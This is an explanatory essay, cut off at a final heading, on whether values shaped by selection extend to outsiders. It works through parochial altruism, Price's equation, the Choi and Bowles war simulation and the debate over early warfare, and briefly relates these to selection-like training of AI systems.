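# Whether values shaped by selection extend beyond the group that shaped them

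## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Parochial altruism means making sacrifices to help members of one's own group while being indifferent or hostile to everyone else. One example is the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia near the borders with Kenya and South Sudan. They fight with neighbouring peoples, mostly in livestock raids, and one count recorded nine raids and 15 deaths in 18 months in the border district of Kibish. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, found that men from Kibish were also more willing than men from the quieter interior to give up money so that an unknown fellow Nyangatom would have more.

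Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 how such a pattern might arise. A man who sacrifices himself for his comrades often leaves no children, but a tribe with many such men "would be victorious over most other tribes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* quotes this passage as the first statement of selection between groups. People also give to strangers abroad whom they will never meet. If people came to care about each other because caring helped their group beat other groups, we might instead expect them to care only about members of their own group.

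The question is whether the process that produced a value determines its scope, which is the set of individuals whose welfare the value takes into account. The question now also applies to AI, because developers build AI systems through processes that keep whatever scores best, and sometimes make groups of AI agents compete.

### Favouring insiders, ignoring outsiders, wishing them harm

Altruism is behaviour that benefits another and leaves the one who acts worse off. Biologists measure that loss in expected offspring and disregard intentions, so a sterile worker ant that spends its life tending the queen's young counts as extremely altruistic. Experimenters who study people usually measure the loss in money. Some heroism does not meet the biological definition. *Cooperation and conflict*, a report of field experiments in Northern Ireland, gives the example of the civilians who took pleasure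 boats to Dunkirk in 1940 at great risk to themselves, and cautions that such cooperation need not lower anyone's lifetime reproduction.

An act can also harm both the actor and someone else, which biologists call spite. In *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) sort social acts by their effects on the actor and on others. When there are two groups, a single act can fall into two categories. A man who risks his life in a raid to enlarge his group's herds is altruistic toward his own people and spiteful toward the people he robs.

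An individual's own group is its in-group, whose members are insiders. Any other group is an out-group, whose members are outsiders. Parochialism means giving insiders' welfare more weight than outsiders', and it can extend to hostility. Someone who gives 100 euros to the clinic in her own village and 20 to the clinic in the next one favours insiders but still cares about outsiders. Her neighbour, who gives 100 euros at home and never thinks about the next village, is indifferent to outsiders. A third villager, who pays to have the other clinic closed, is hostile to them.

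Researchers have often conflated these two motives. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, use the older labels "in-group love" and "out-group hate" and review the hypothesis that the two evolved jointly. The usual definition of parochial altruism doesn't separate them, since it covers people who help insiders while "not benefitting or even harming" outsiders. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, therefore proposed calling parochial altruism weak if the altruist fails to help outsiders and strong if the altruist harms them. Böhm suspects that the move from weak to strong depends on conditions of its own, so evidence for the weak form is not automatically evidence for the strong one.

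### Two weights

A formula makes the differences exact. Böhm and colleagues describe an agent's preferences by

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

where x is the agent's own payoff, xᵢ the payoff of a representative insider and xₒ that of a representative outsider. The weights work as exchange rates. An agent with α = 0.5 will give up as much as 50 cents for an insider to gain a euro.

A selfish agent has α = γ = 0. A universalist has α = γ, but this equality shows concern only if both are above zero, because a selfish agent also treats everyone alike. An agent with γ below α favours insiders. If γ is zero, the agent neglects outsiders, and if γ is negative, it is hostile and will accept a loss to make them lose. An agent can favour insiders and still wish outsiders well, so comparing γ with α and checking the sign of γ are separate steps.

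Suppose an agent, an insider and an outsider have 10 euros each. The agent can leave things as they are, or pay 2 euros for an action that gives the insider 6 and takes 4 from the outsider. The payoffs are either (10, 10, 10) or (8, 16, 6).

| Agent | α | γ | u, leaving things alone | u, acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | leaves things alone |
| Universalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 19 | leaves things alone |
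| Favours insiders, cares about outsiders | 0.5 | 0.3 | 18 | 17.8 | leaves things alone |
| Neglects outsiders | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 16 | acts |
| Hostile to outsiders | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10 | 13 | acts |

All the agents except the selfish one care equally about the insider, but they differ in how much they count the outsider's loss. This choice doesn't distinguish neglect from hostility, because the neglectful and hostile agents both act. To distinguish them, the agent must also be offered a harmless alternative, (8, 16, 10), that requires the same sacrifice. The neglectful agent is indifferent between the harmless and harmful versions, valuing each at 16, while the hostile agent prefers the harmful one, by 13 to 11. The universalist, who refused to help at the outsider's expense, now chooses to help, by 21 to 20.

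Selfishness also makes γ harder to measure. A wholly selfish person keeps the money whether the recipient would be an insider or an outsider, and so looks impartial. Böhm and colleagues therefore also had people divide money between an insider and an outsider while the divider's own payment stayed fixed.

### Selection within groups and between groups

Altruism is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because of what happens inside a group. Members who do not help still receive help, save the cost and leave more offspring. Even a group made up entirely of altruists is open to a single selfish mutant, whose descendants will gradually take it over. Darwin's answer was that groups with many altruists do better than groups with few. Whether altruism spreads depends on which effect is larger, and an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two. In the version for a population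 divided into groups, which Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets out, the change that selection makes to the average of a trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + E[Cov(wⱼₖ, zⱼₖ)]

Here zⱼₖ is the trait of individual k in group j, for instance 1 for an altruist and 0 otherwise, and wⱼₖ is that individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Zⱼ and Wⱼ are the averages of these within group j. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The first term is between-group selection, which is positive if groups with a higher share of altruists tend to produce more offspring per head. The second is within-group selection, which is the covariance inside each group, averaged over the groups (E stands for this average). A further term covers differences between parents and offspring, and is zero if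 offspring copy their parents exactly.

In 1998, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson gave a worked example, which Gildenhuys (2003) reprints in *The Evolution of Altruism*. There are two groups of 100, and everyone has a base of 10 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 offspring and provides benefits worth 5 offspring in total, spread over the other 99 members of its group.

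| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | |
| Size afterwards | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists afterwards | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

The share of altruists falls within each group but rises overall, because the group where most of them live grows faster. In the equation, the between-group term is +0.030 and the within-group term is −0.014, which add up to the rise of 0.016.

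The result depends on how unevenly the altruists are spread. If the groups had started with 30 and 70 percent altruists, the same costs and benefits would have cut the overall share to 49.5 percent. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) measures this unevenness with r, the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. In the original example r is 0.36, and with the 30–70 split it is 0.16. Altruism breaks even when r is about a fifth. This agrees with Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, which says that altruism spreads if r times the benefit exceeds the cost. In Hamilton's rule r stands for the relatedness of helper and recipient, but the 2011 paper shows that the two meanings are equivalent. The unevenness also has to be renewed, and in Sober and Wilson's model this happens because the groups merge and divide again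 each cycle, with a new assortment of members.

Gildenhuys objects to interpreting these numbers as group selection. The calculation uses only the offspring of altruists and non-altruists, with no value for "group fitness", so in his view there is no force of group selection, only a gene that does well among altruists and badly elsewhere. Gardner defines a group's fitness as the average of its members' and regards kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process. He also stresses that Price's equation is an identity, true by definition, so it yields no predictions until someone supplies the costs, benefits and groupings. There is agreement on the arithmetic but not on which description identifies the cause.

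Suppose that each altruist in the example had spread its 5 units of benefit over all 199 other individuals rather than over its own group. Non-altruists everywhere would have received slightly more than altruists did, without giving anything up, and the altruists' share would have fallen from 50 to 47.9 percent. For this kind of altruism to spread, most of the benefit has to stay inside the group.

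But the numbers do not show how help stays within the group. The altruists might have γ = 0 and turn away any outsider who appeared, or they might help whoever is nearby and never have an outsider nearby. Both produce the same table, and the altruists' behavior would differ only if an outsider appeared. The second arrangement exists in birds. Many feed whatever chick is in the nest, which is nearly always their own, and cuckoos exploit this by laying eggs in other birds' nests. Explaining hostility requires a further assumption, since nobody in the example can harm the other group. Because fitness in the equation is relative, a group would gain from shrinking its rivals as well as from growing, and the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles based a simulation of war on that possibility.

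### Selection-like training

Selection does not require living things. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) recounts that Price wrote that it applies to collections of inanimate objects. In AI, a policy is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into actions, and selection-like training is any process that keeps or strengthens the policies that score best. In evolutionary search, a program scores many variants of a policy, copies the best with small changes and discards the rest. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts one policy so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. Competition between deployed systems also counts if customers keep the ones that perform well and drop the others.

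Whoever sets the score also chooses the level at which selection acts, such as the individual or the group. When poultry breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs, they often selected birds that pecked and cannibalised their neighbours, which could lower the output of the whole coop. Breeders then tried breeding from every hen in the most productive coops. In one case that Tiokhin and colleagues describe, mortality fell from 68 to 9 percent within a few generations and laying rose from 91 to 237 eggs. An AI developer can likewise score each agent alone or score a team as a whole.

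### Values, and behaviour that merely pays

An agent with both weights at zero will still help if it gains by helping. Take the earlier choice between (10, 10, 10) and (8, 16, 6), and suppose that the insider will repay 3 euros. The selfish agent will act because it ends up with 11 euros, and an observer could mistake it for a parochial altruist. Without the repayment, it would not act. A value, meaning a weight other than zero, still affects the agent's choices when it gets nothing in return, whether repayment, reputation or escape from punishment. To detect a value, an experimenter has to remove those returns but keep a stake, meaning a real cost to the agent of giving to others.

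A harmful act is just as ambiguous. An agent with α = 0 and γ = −0.6 also chooses to act, by 4.4 to 4, although it doesn't care about the insider who gains. Böhm and colleagues point out that people in conflict games who pay into a fund that helps one side and hurts the other may likewise do so because of a high α, a low γ or some mixture of the two.

Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone is ever ultimately altruistic. *Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning building. A psychological egoist holds that her ultimate aim is some benefit to herself, whether she knows it or not. The weights α and γ do not resolve this dispute. If Pam rescues people for the satisfaction of it, and would do so unseen and unrewarded, her choices are still those of someone with a positive α. The question of scope is whether she would also rescue an outsider.

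A disposition can also fail to benefit the agent who has it now, even if it was advantageous in the process that produced it. A bird that feeds a young cuckoo gains no offspring by doing so. The habit of feeding spread because, over many generations, the chick in the nest was usually the bird's own.

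## War and altruism evolving together: the Choi and Bowles simulation

Members of a group can help only each other without bearing outsiders any ill will, so hostility needs its own explanation. One old candidate is war. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked whether altruism and hostility to outsiders could have spread together even though selection works against each one alone. Hostility, like altruism, puts the individual at a disadvantage, because someone hostile to neighbouring groups loses the chance to trade with them and may die fighting them. But hostility also starts wars, and Choi and Bowles reasoned that groups with many members willing to die for each other would tend to win them.

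They checked this reasoning with an agent-based simulation, a program that tracks artificial individuals as they interact, reproduce and die.

### Four types of forager

Each individual in the simulation has two genes. One makes it an altruist or a non-altruist, and the other makes it parochial or tolerant.

| Type | Pays for its group's public good | Hostile to other groups | Fights in wars | Gains from peaceful contact |
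|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist | no | yes | no | no |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | no | no | yes |
| Tolerant non-altruist | no | no | no | yes |

The simulated population has 20 groups of 26 people, each roughly the size of one generation in a coalition of three foraging bands. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) gives the order of events. Everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist, so the other types first appear through mutation. In each generation the groups meet in pairs, and some of them fight. The members of each group then play a public-goods game, have offspring and die. Finally, 25 percent of each group's young leave and join randomly chosen groups. The program repeats this 50,000 times, or about 1.25 million years at 25 years per generation.

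In the public-goods game, each altruist pays a cost c to produce a benefit b, which all n members of the group share equally. Choi and Bowles require that

b > c > b/n

The first inequality means that a contribution is worth more to the group than it costs the contributor. The second means that the contributor's own share of the benefit is less than the cost. With their values of b = 0.02, c = 0.01 and n = 26, an altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back less than 0.001. But if everyone contributes, each member ends up 0.01 ahead. Economists call this a social dilemma, because each member does better by not contributing but all do better if everyone contributes.

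Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to become parents. Offspring inherit each gene from either parent with equal probability, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist can have children of all four types. Choi and Bowles chose this rule so that altruism and parochialism would not be genetically linked. They also fixed group size, so an altruistic group has no more offspring than a selfish one unless it takes territory in a war. In Sober and Wilson's example, by contrast, the more altruistic group grew faster.

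### One encounter

Suppose 40 percent of group i are tolerant and 50 percent are parochial altruists, while 60 percent of group j are tolerant and 30 percent are parochial altruists.

The probability of a hostile meeting is one minus the product of the two tolerant shares, or 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. This equals the chance that at least one of two people is parochial when one is drawn at random from each group. When the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant individual gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group. Each tolerant member therefore gains about 0.016 in group i and 0.010 in group j, at least as much as an altruist contributes to the public good. Parochial individuals gain nothing.

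A hostile meeting ends all trade but does not always lead to war. The probability of war is the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, here 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Evenly matched groups therefore do not go to war, and Choi and Bowles note that people and other primates also tend to avoid evenly matched fights. If there is a war, the group with more fighters wins with a probability of one half plus half the difference, which is 0.6 for group i. Otherwise the war is a draw, with a probability of 0.4, so group j cannot win.

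| Outcome | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| Peace and trade | 24% |
| Hostility without war | 60.8% |
| War, won by group i | 9.1% |
| War, ending in a draw | 6.1% |

In any war, 14 percent of the fighters on each side die, on average 1.8 of the 13 in group i and 1.1 of the 8 or so in group j. If group i wins, each remaining member of group j, fighter or not, also dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, which here is about 0.5. Group j therefore loses, on average, between 13 and 14 of its 26 members. Children of the winners move into the empty places.

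The effect on the parochial gene is small. In group i its share falls from 60 to 57 percent, because every fighter who died carried it. In group j it rises from 40 to 48 percent, because the newcomers come from group i. Across both groups it rises from 50 to 52 percent. But in a draw the gene only loses carriers, and if each group then replaces its own dead, the combined share drops to 47 percent. On average, a war between these groups raises the share by about a quarter of a percentage point. More lopsided wars have much larger effects. Once the difference between the groups' shares of fighters reaches 40 percentage points, under the rule, every remaining member of a defeated group dies.

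### Two long-lived states

Over many thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most individuals are tolerant non-altruists, only 4 percent are parochial altruists, and 24 percent of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds are parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings are hostile.

Each state sustains itself. When most neighbours are tolerant, parochial individuals miss out on a lot of trade, and because there are few wars, altruists get little in return for their sacrifices. When most neighbours are hostile, there is hardly any trade to miss, and a group short of fighters may not survive. A chance run of mutations, migrations and victories can still tip the population from one state to the other. These shifts are rare but abrupt, and some take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000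 years.

Wars are most frequent when between 40 and 70 percent of the population are parochial altruists, because that is when groups differ most in strength. Above that level, most groups have so many fighters that few expect to win easily. In the warlike state, war still kills 3.6 percent of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles compared this with an estimate for real foragers that was more than three times as high, and concluded that their mechanism does not need an implausible amount of killing.

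Most wars in the simulation are between a group with many parochial altruists and a group with fewer. When a fighter's sacrifice helps to win such a war, most of those who benefit are parochial altruists too. Sober and Wilson's altruists also depended on being spread unevenly among groups, but that unevenness arose when groups merged and divided again, whereas here it comes from the pattern of wars.

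Anything that makes groups more alike weakens the effect. With larger groups or more migration, Choi and Bowles found fewer parochial altruists and fewer war deaths, because there were fewer mismatched pairs of groups to fight and each victory changed the population less. Killing more of the losing side's civilians increased both. Raising the death rate among fighters increased war deaths at first, then reduced them, because too few parochial altruists survived to start wars. Plausible changes to how much altruists gave up for the public good, or how much it provided, made little difference.

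### What follows from the assumptions

Some of this follows from how Choi and Bowles defined the types. Only parochial altruists fight, so tolerant altruists contribute to their group's public good but won't defend the group against a raid. If a group of only tolerant altruists met a group of parochial altruists, war would be certain, and the tolerant group would lose and all its members would die. People who trade with their neighbours may also fight when those neighbours attack, but the model has no such type.

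The gains from trade are also an assumption, and the peaceful state depends on them. Without them, a parochial non-altruist would do exactly as well as a tolerant one, so selection would not act directly against the parochial one.

Tolerant altruists stay rare because nothing offsets what they lose by being altruistic. They gain as much from trade as tolerant non-altruists, but are about 0.009 worse off after the public-goods game. Their generosity makes their group richer, but the extra wealth doesn't help the group have more offspring or win more wars. Selection removes the few tolerant altruists that mutation and mixed marriages keep producing.

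No type in the simulation ever gives anything up for an outsider. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices only for their own group, and trade leaves them better off. Choi and Bowles expect tolerant altruists in experiments with real people to give to insiders and outsiders alike, but the simulation contains no such giving. The model has no universalist type, with both α and γ above zero, so its results cannot show how people who care about everyone would fare.

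Several of Choi and Bowles's other choices made it harder for altruism to spread: random mating, freely mixing genes and fixed group sizes. They also tried a version in which the victorious fighters kill fewer of the losers and have children with the survivors, and parochial altruism did even better.

### How deadly was early war?

A simulation can show that a process is possible, but whether it happened depends on how people lived and died. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where Bowles is a professor, biologists are doubtful mainly because most think human groups differ too little genetically for selection between groups to matter. In Sober and Wilson's example, altruism needed about a fifth of the variation to lie between groups. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) gives a median estimate of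 only 7.5 percent for hunter-gatherers. But war can strengthen selection between groups, because a losing group may disappear altogether.

Bowles used Price's equation to work out the largest cost of altruism, c*, that war could sustain:

c* = 2kλ · [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here k is the probability that a group faces a decisive conflict in a given generation. In such a conflict, the losing group vanishes, and the winner doubles in size and splits in two. Since half the groups in these conflicts lose, k is twice the share of all deaths that war causes. λ measures how steeply a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists, F is the fraction of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is again the size of the group.

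Bowles collected 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of the share of deaths caused by war. They average 14 percent and range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 percent at a burial site in Nubia. The best place to apply the formula was Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where he had both genetic data and death rates for neighbouring foragers. Among the Murngin, war caused about 21 percent of deaths, so k is 0.41. With F = 0.04, n = 26 and λ = 2, c* is 0.13, so altruism could spread even if it reduced an altruist's expected offspring by 13 percent. Among the Anbara, where war caused less than 5 percent of deaths, c* is 0.029. Even that is substantial, because without war a 3 percent reduction would cut the share of altruists from 90 to 10 percent in 150 generations.

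The least certain number is λ, which Bowles says nobody can estimate for hunter-gatherers. If λ were 1 instead of 2, every value of c* would be half as large. The death rates could be too high or too low. Archaeologists may prefer to publish burials with signs of violence, and most mobile foragers probably did not bury their dead. On the other hand, many fatal wounds leave no trace on a skeleton. When United States Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had hit bone.

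The 2009 calculation also covers less than the simulation. It includes a gene for altruism but none for parochialism, and the altruist's only effect is to improve the group's chance of winning. Bowles mentions that altruists could do this by fighting or by making the group healthier or more productive. So if the numbers are right, they support the claim that war could sustain costly altruism, but they don't show that altruists had to be hostile to outsiders.

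Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, questioned whether war was common among mobile foragers. They took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard cross-cultural sample and examined all 148 lethal events in the earliest good ethnographies. In 55 percent of the events with clear information, one person killed one other. Many of the killings arose from rivalry over a woman, revenge by a victim's family, or quarrels over things such as insults and stolen honey. Very few were over resources. In 10 of the 21 societies, no killing involved more than one killer. One society, the Tiwi of northern Australia, accounted for 69 of the 148 events and for 38 of the 50 that arose from disputes between groups.

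Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of these killings were homicides, a few were feuds and a minority were acts of war. They had expected this because mobile bands are small, have relatives in other bands, own little worth stealing and have no leader who can order anyone to fight.

Bowles replied the same day, in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), that they had answered a different question. His formula uses the share of all deaths that conflict between groups causes, whether or not other kinds of killing are more common. The Tiwi, for example, stand out in Fry and Söderberg's count, but conflict between groups caused 10 percent of their deaths, which is below Bowles's average. He also argued that the sample underestimates early war, because it leaves out settled hunter-gatherers and archaeological evidence, and because the societies in it lived under states that suppressed fighting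 and in a far steadier climate than that of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. Fry and Söderberg had objected that some of his data included deaths in conflicts with people who weren't hunter-gatherers. That applied to two of his 23 estimates, and dropping them lowers the average only from 14 to 13 percent.

Bowles has the stronger argument about the death rate, because a list of killings cannot establish a rate without the total number of deaths. But Fry and Söderberg's evidence is relevant to how he converts deaths into an equivalent number of conquests, in which the winners take over the land of a group that has disappeared. Bowles argues that the motive for a killing is irrelevant to evolution as long as several members of one group cooperated in killing a member of another. He is right about the motive, but the consequences matter. A revenge killing adds to the death rate just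 as a killing in a conquest does, yet the killers' children may never live on the victim's land.

Researchers still disagree about how much war there was. Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, describes one side that considers war an ancient force in human evolution and another that considers it recent. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to differing definitions of war, the way states pacified the societies that ethnographers visited, and doubts about how representative the archaeological finds are. Surveys of the evidence find war among mobile foragers, but its frequency and severity vary greatly.

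### Genes or culture

Even if early war was deadly enough, it may not have favoured altruism for the reason Choi and Bowles gave. In *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, Rusch (2014) reviewed the theory and warned of two pitfalls in interpreting the most widely used models.

A fighter who survives a victory shares in its benefits, which may offset part of the apparent sacrifice. Choi and Bowles acknowledged this but found that the extra risk of death far outweighed the fighter's share in their simulation. That share appears as the term 1/n in Bowles's formula, and removing it lowers the largest sacrifice at which altruism could still spread among the Murngin from 0.13 to 0.07.

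Rusch also warns that assumptions about the frequency and structure of conflict can unintentionally make group members closely related. In the encounter between groups i and j, about half of group j after a victory are children of people in group i, so many of them are siblings or cousins. When they later risk their lives for each other, they are often helping relatives. Choi and Bowles wrote that preferential association with close kin played no part in their results. Their individuals do not seek out relatives, but frequent conquest could still surround them with relatives. This doesn't refute the result for anyone who regards kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process, but it makes the result less of a departure from ordinary family altruism. Lehmann and Feldman's model, which *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* (2017) summarises, explicitly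 gives kin selection a key role in young men's bravery in war, even in large groups where average relatedness is low.

In their 2016 overview, Rusch and colleagues accepted that the simulation is logically consistent, provided that early wars were as frequent and brutal as Choi and Bowles assumed and had the same strategic structure. They called the evidence for those assumptions mixed. In 2025, Böhm and colleagues wrote that critics had attacked the assumptions that fit the model to human genetics so heavily that most scholars now consider the genetic interpretation implausible. Choi and Bowles themselves had said there was no evidence that the two genes in their simulation exist, and claimed only that such genes, if they did exist, could have evolved together with war.

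The same model can describe culture, with people learning altruism and parochialism from parents, peers and teachers. A group's habits can then change within a lifetime or a few generations. Bowles thought his argument applied even more strongly to culture, because groups differ more in their customs than in their genes. Migration also erodes cultural differences less than genetic ones, because newcomers can adopt local customs. And a defeated group may copy the winners, so a custom can spread without anyone replacing the losers.

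Böhm and colleagues consider the cultural reading still open, and their own tests of its predictions gave mixed results. The simulation's results don't apply to it, because the 3.6 percent of deaths, the shifts within 200 generations and the effect of migration all came from rules for inheriting genes. A cultural version would need rules for who copies whom, and it would allow parochialism to change much faster. Choi and Bowles pointed to ample evidence that teaching, and even accidental exposure, can redirect or override people's parochialism.

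## Favouritism without war, and cooperation that spreads more widely

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war made hostility to outsiders advantageous and allowed altruism to spread. Other researchers have built models that leave out war or give outsiders a different role, and these show how much of altruism's limited scope depends on war.

### Coloured tags on a grid

The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod built a model without war in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each inherits one of four colours, which its neighbours can see, and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours. This gives four possible strategies: help everyone, help no one, help only your own colour (which Hammond and Axelrod called ethnocentric), or help only other colours.

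In each period an immigrant with random traits arrives, and every agent starts with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. That chance falls by one percentage point for each neighbour the agent helps and rises by three for each neighbour that helps it. Offspring settle on an empty square next to the parent and inherit its colour and rules, apart from rare mutations. Each agent then has a 10 percent chance of dying. Agents remember nothing and cannot recognise relatives.

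Hammond and Axelrod ran the program ten times, for 2,000 periods each, starting from an empty grid. Over the last 100 periods, 76 percent of agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25 percent expected if selection had no effect.

This happens because offspring stay close to their parents. After a while the grid consists of patches of relatives that share a colour and a strategy, so an agent that helps its own colour is mostly helping others with the same strategy. Agents that help everyone do just as well in the middle of a patch of their own kind, but worse at its edge. Suppose a patch of green ethnocentric agents borders a patch of blue agents that help everyone, and each agent on the border has three neighbours of its own colour and one of the other. The green agent helps three neighbours and gets help from four, which gives it a 21 percent chance of reproducing if there is an empty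 square beside it. The blue agent helps four and gets help from three, which gives it a 17 percent chance. Green agents therefore tend to spread into the squares that open up along the border.

Critics doubt that Hammond and Axelrod's model explains much about ethnic favouritism. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, points out that agents deal only with their immediate neighbours, most of whom are clones. People, by contrast, favour unrelated members of their group. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from the model and found that even more cooperation evolved. He also found that the original results were sensitive to assumptions about geography. So the clustering is enough to sustain cooperation, and the colours mainly let agents restrict who benefits from it.

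The model still shows that favouritism can evolve without fighting. Its ethnocentric agents never attack anyone and behave as if α were positive and γ zero. Agents of other colours lose ground only because the ethnocentric agents don't help them.

### Why helping outsiders loses

This result can also arise without clustering on a grid. Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh, in *Evolution of parochial altruism by multilevel selection* (2011), studied a population in which individuals meet insiders and outsiders and can treat them differently. Groups compete by growing. A group whose members do well grows until it splits, and another group disappears to make room. Under these conditions, selection can favour individuals who help only insiders over those who help everyone.

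Price's equation shows why. Helping an insider at least makes the helper's own group grow, while helping an outsider makes a competing group grow. Unless the outsider or the outsider's group gives something back, helping outsiders puts the helper at a disadvantage within its group and puts the group at a disadvantage against other groups.

*Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition between groups. Strategy assortativity is the tendency to be matched with others who behave as you do. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3 each time help is given. In a population where everyone helps everyone, each person gains a net 2 per meeting. A parochial newcomer also gains a net 2 when it meets someone of its own kind, but gains 3 when it meets a helper from another group, because it accepts the help and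 gives none. The paper finds that parochialism always wins if assortativity is strong enough.

Parochial helpers also start to spread more easily in a mostly selfish population. With the same costs and benefits, and two groups of equal size, universal helpers do better than the selfish majority only if more than a third of their encounters are with their own kind. For parochial helpers the threshold is only a fifth, because they don't help selfish outsiders.

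### Repeated dealings and competing groups

In the models so far, individuals cannot respond to how a partner behaved last time. Many biologists and economists think such responses are the main reason people cooperate. On this view, our ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again, and mistaking a single meeting for the start of a relationship did less harm than ruining a real one. People therefore came to treat any member of their own group as a long-term partner. Outsiders don't trigger this habit, but the account doesn't require any ill will toward them.

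Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, compared this explanation with competition between groups, and then combined the two. Their simulated population has 40 groups of 24 individuals, who play a game in pairs. Each player starts a round with an endowment of 1. One player transfers any part of it to the other, and the amount transferred doubles. The other player can then transfer any part of their own endowment back, and this also doubles. Each player ends the round with 2 if both give everything, and with 1 if neither gives anything.

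A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Escalators give more than they received until both players are giving everything. De-escalators give less than they received, so two of them end up giving nothing. Ambiguous reciprocators give more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one, and settle somewhere in between. Efferson and colleagues found that ambiguous reciprocators, which most earlier models left out, ruin cooperation even when partners meet 100 times.

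An example shows how. A cautious escalator gives 0.2 plus 80 percent of what its partner last gave, while a lavish one gives 0.8 plus 20 percent. An ambiguous player gives 0.4 plus 40 percent, and a de-escalator gives half of what it received. After enough rounds, each pair settles at these levels:

| Pair | Transfers per round | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two escalators of either kind | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
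| Ambiguous player and cautious escalator | 0.71 and 0.76 | 1.82 and 1.65 |
| Ambiguous player and lavish escalator | 0.78 and 0.96 | 2.13 and 1.61 |
| Two ambiguous players | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.67 and 1.67 |
| De-escalator and ambiguous player | 0.25 and 0.50 | 1.75 and 1.00 |
| Two de-escalators | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

An ambiguous player earns less among cautious escalators than they earn from each other, but it earns more among lavish escalators. When escalators meet only each other, both kinds give everything and earn 2, so selection favours neither and the lavish kind may become common by chance. Ambiguous players then spread, and de-escalators in turn spread among them. In the simulations, cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues ruled out ambiguous strategies in advance. Increasing the number of meetings to 1,000 made little or no difference.

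Competition between groups did little better on its own. In this version, all games are played once, each individual plays one insider and one outsider, and pairs of groups sometimes compete, with the richer group more likely to win. Efferson and colleagues intend this competition to cover anything from violent conflict to one group's culture displacing another's. Cooperation among insiders evolved only if few individuals migrated, differences in wealth affected the outcome of competition very strongly, and migration came before the game. If individuals migrated after the game, they took their gains with them, and a cooperative group was no longer richer when it had to compete.

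Which groups compete also matters. When a cooperative group wins, it replaces the loser with an offshoot of itself. If groups never move, its next opponent may be that offshoot, which is just as cooperative. *The cancellation effect at the group level* shows that such local competition can significantly hinder the evolution of cooperation. In the related dispute over early war, Bowles's critics argued about how many people died, but Efferson and colleagues point out that even a reliable death rate would not be enough to resolve it, because one would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

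Together, the two mechanisms often produced far more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone, an effect the paper calls super-additive. Repeated meetings allow escalators to become common, and competition between groups removes groups in which ambiguous players have started to undermine the escalators. This worked although only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies lay between groups, about the same share as Bowles reported for genetic variation among hunter-gatherers. The combination did not succeed under all conditions, but it sometimes did even with high migration and groups that never moved.

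The same individuals evolved low opening transfers and de-escalation toward outsiders. Most models of parochialism rule out a wider scope from the start, because the kindest thing an agent can do to an outsider is withhold help. Here agents could have evolved generosity toward outsiders but did not. Their behaviour is closer to neglect than to hostility, though, because the pressure against generosity was weak. An individual played 100 rounds with an insider and only one with an outsider, so its treatment of outsiders hardly affected its success and was partly the result of random drift.

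### The game in Papua New Guinea

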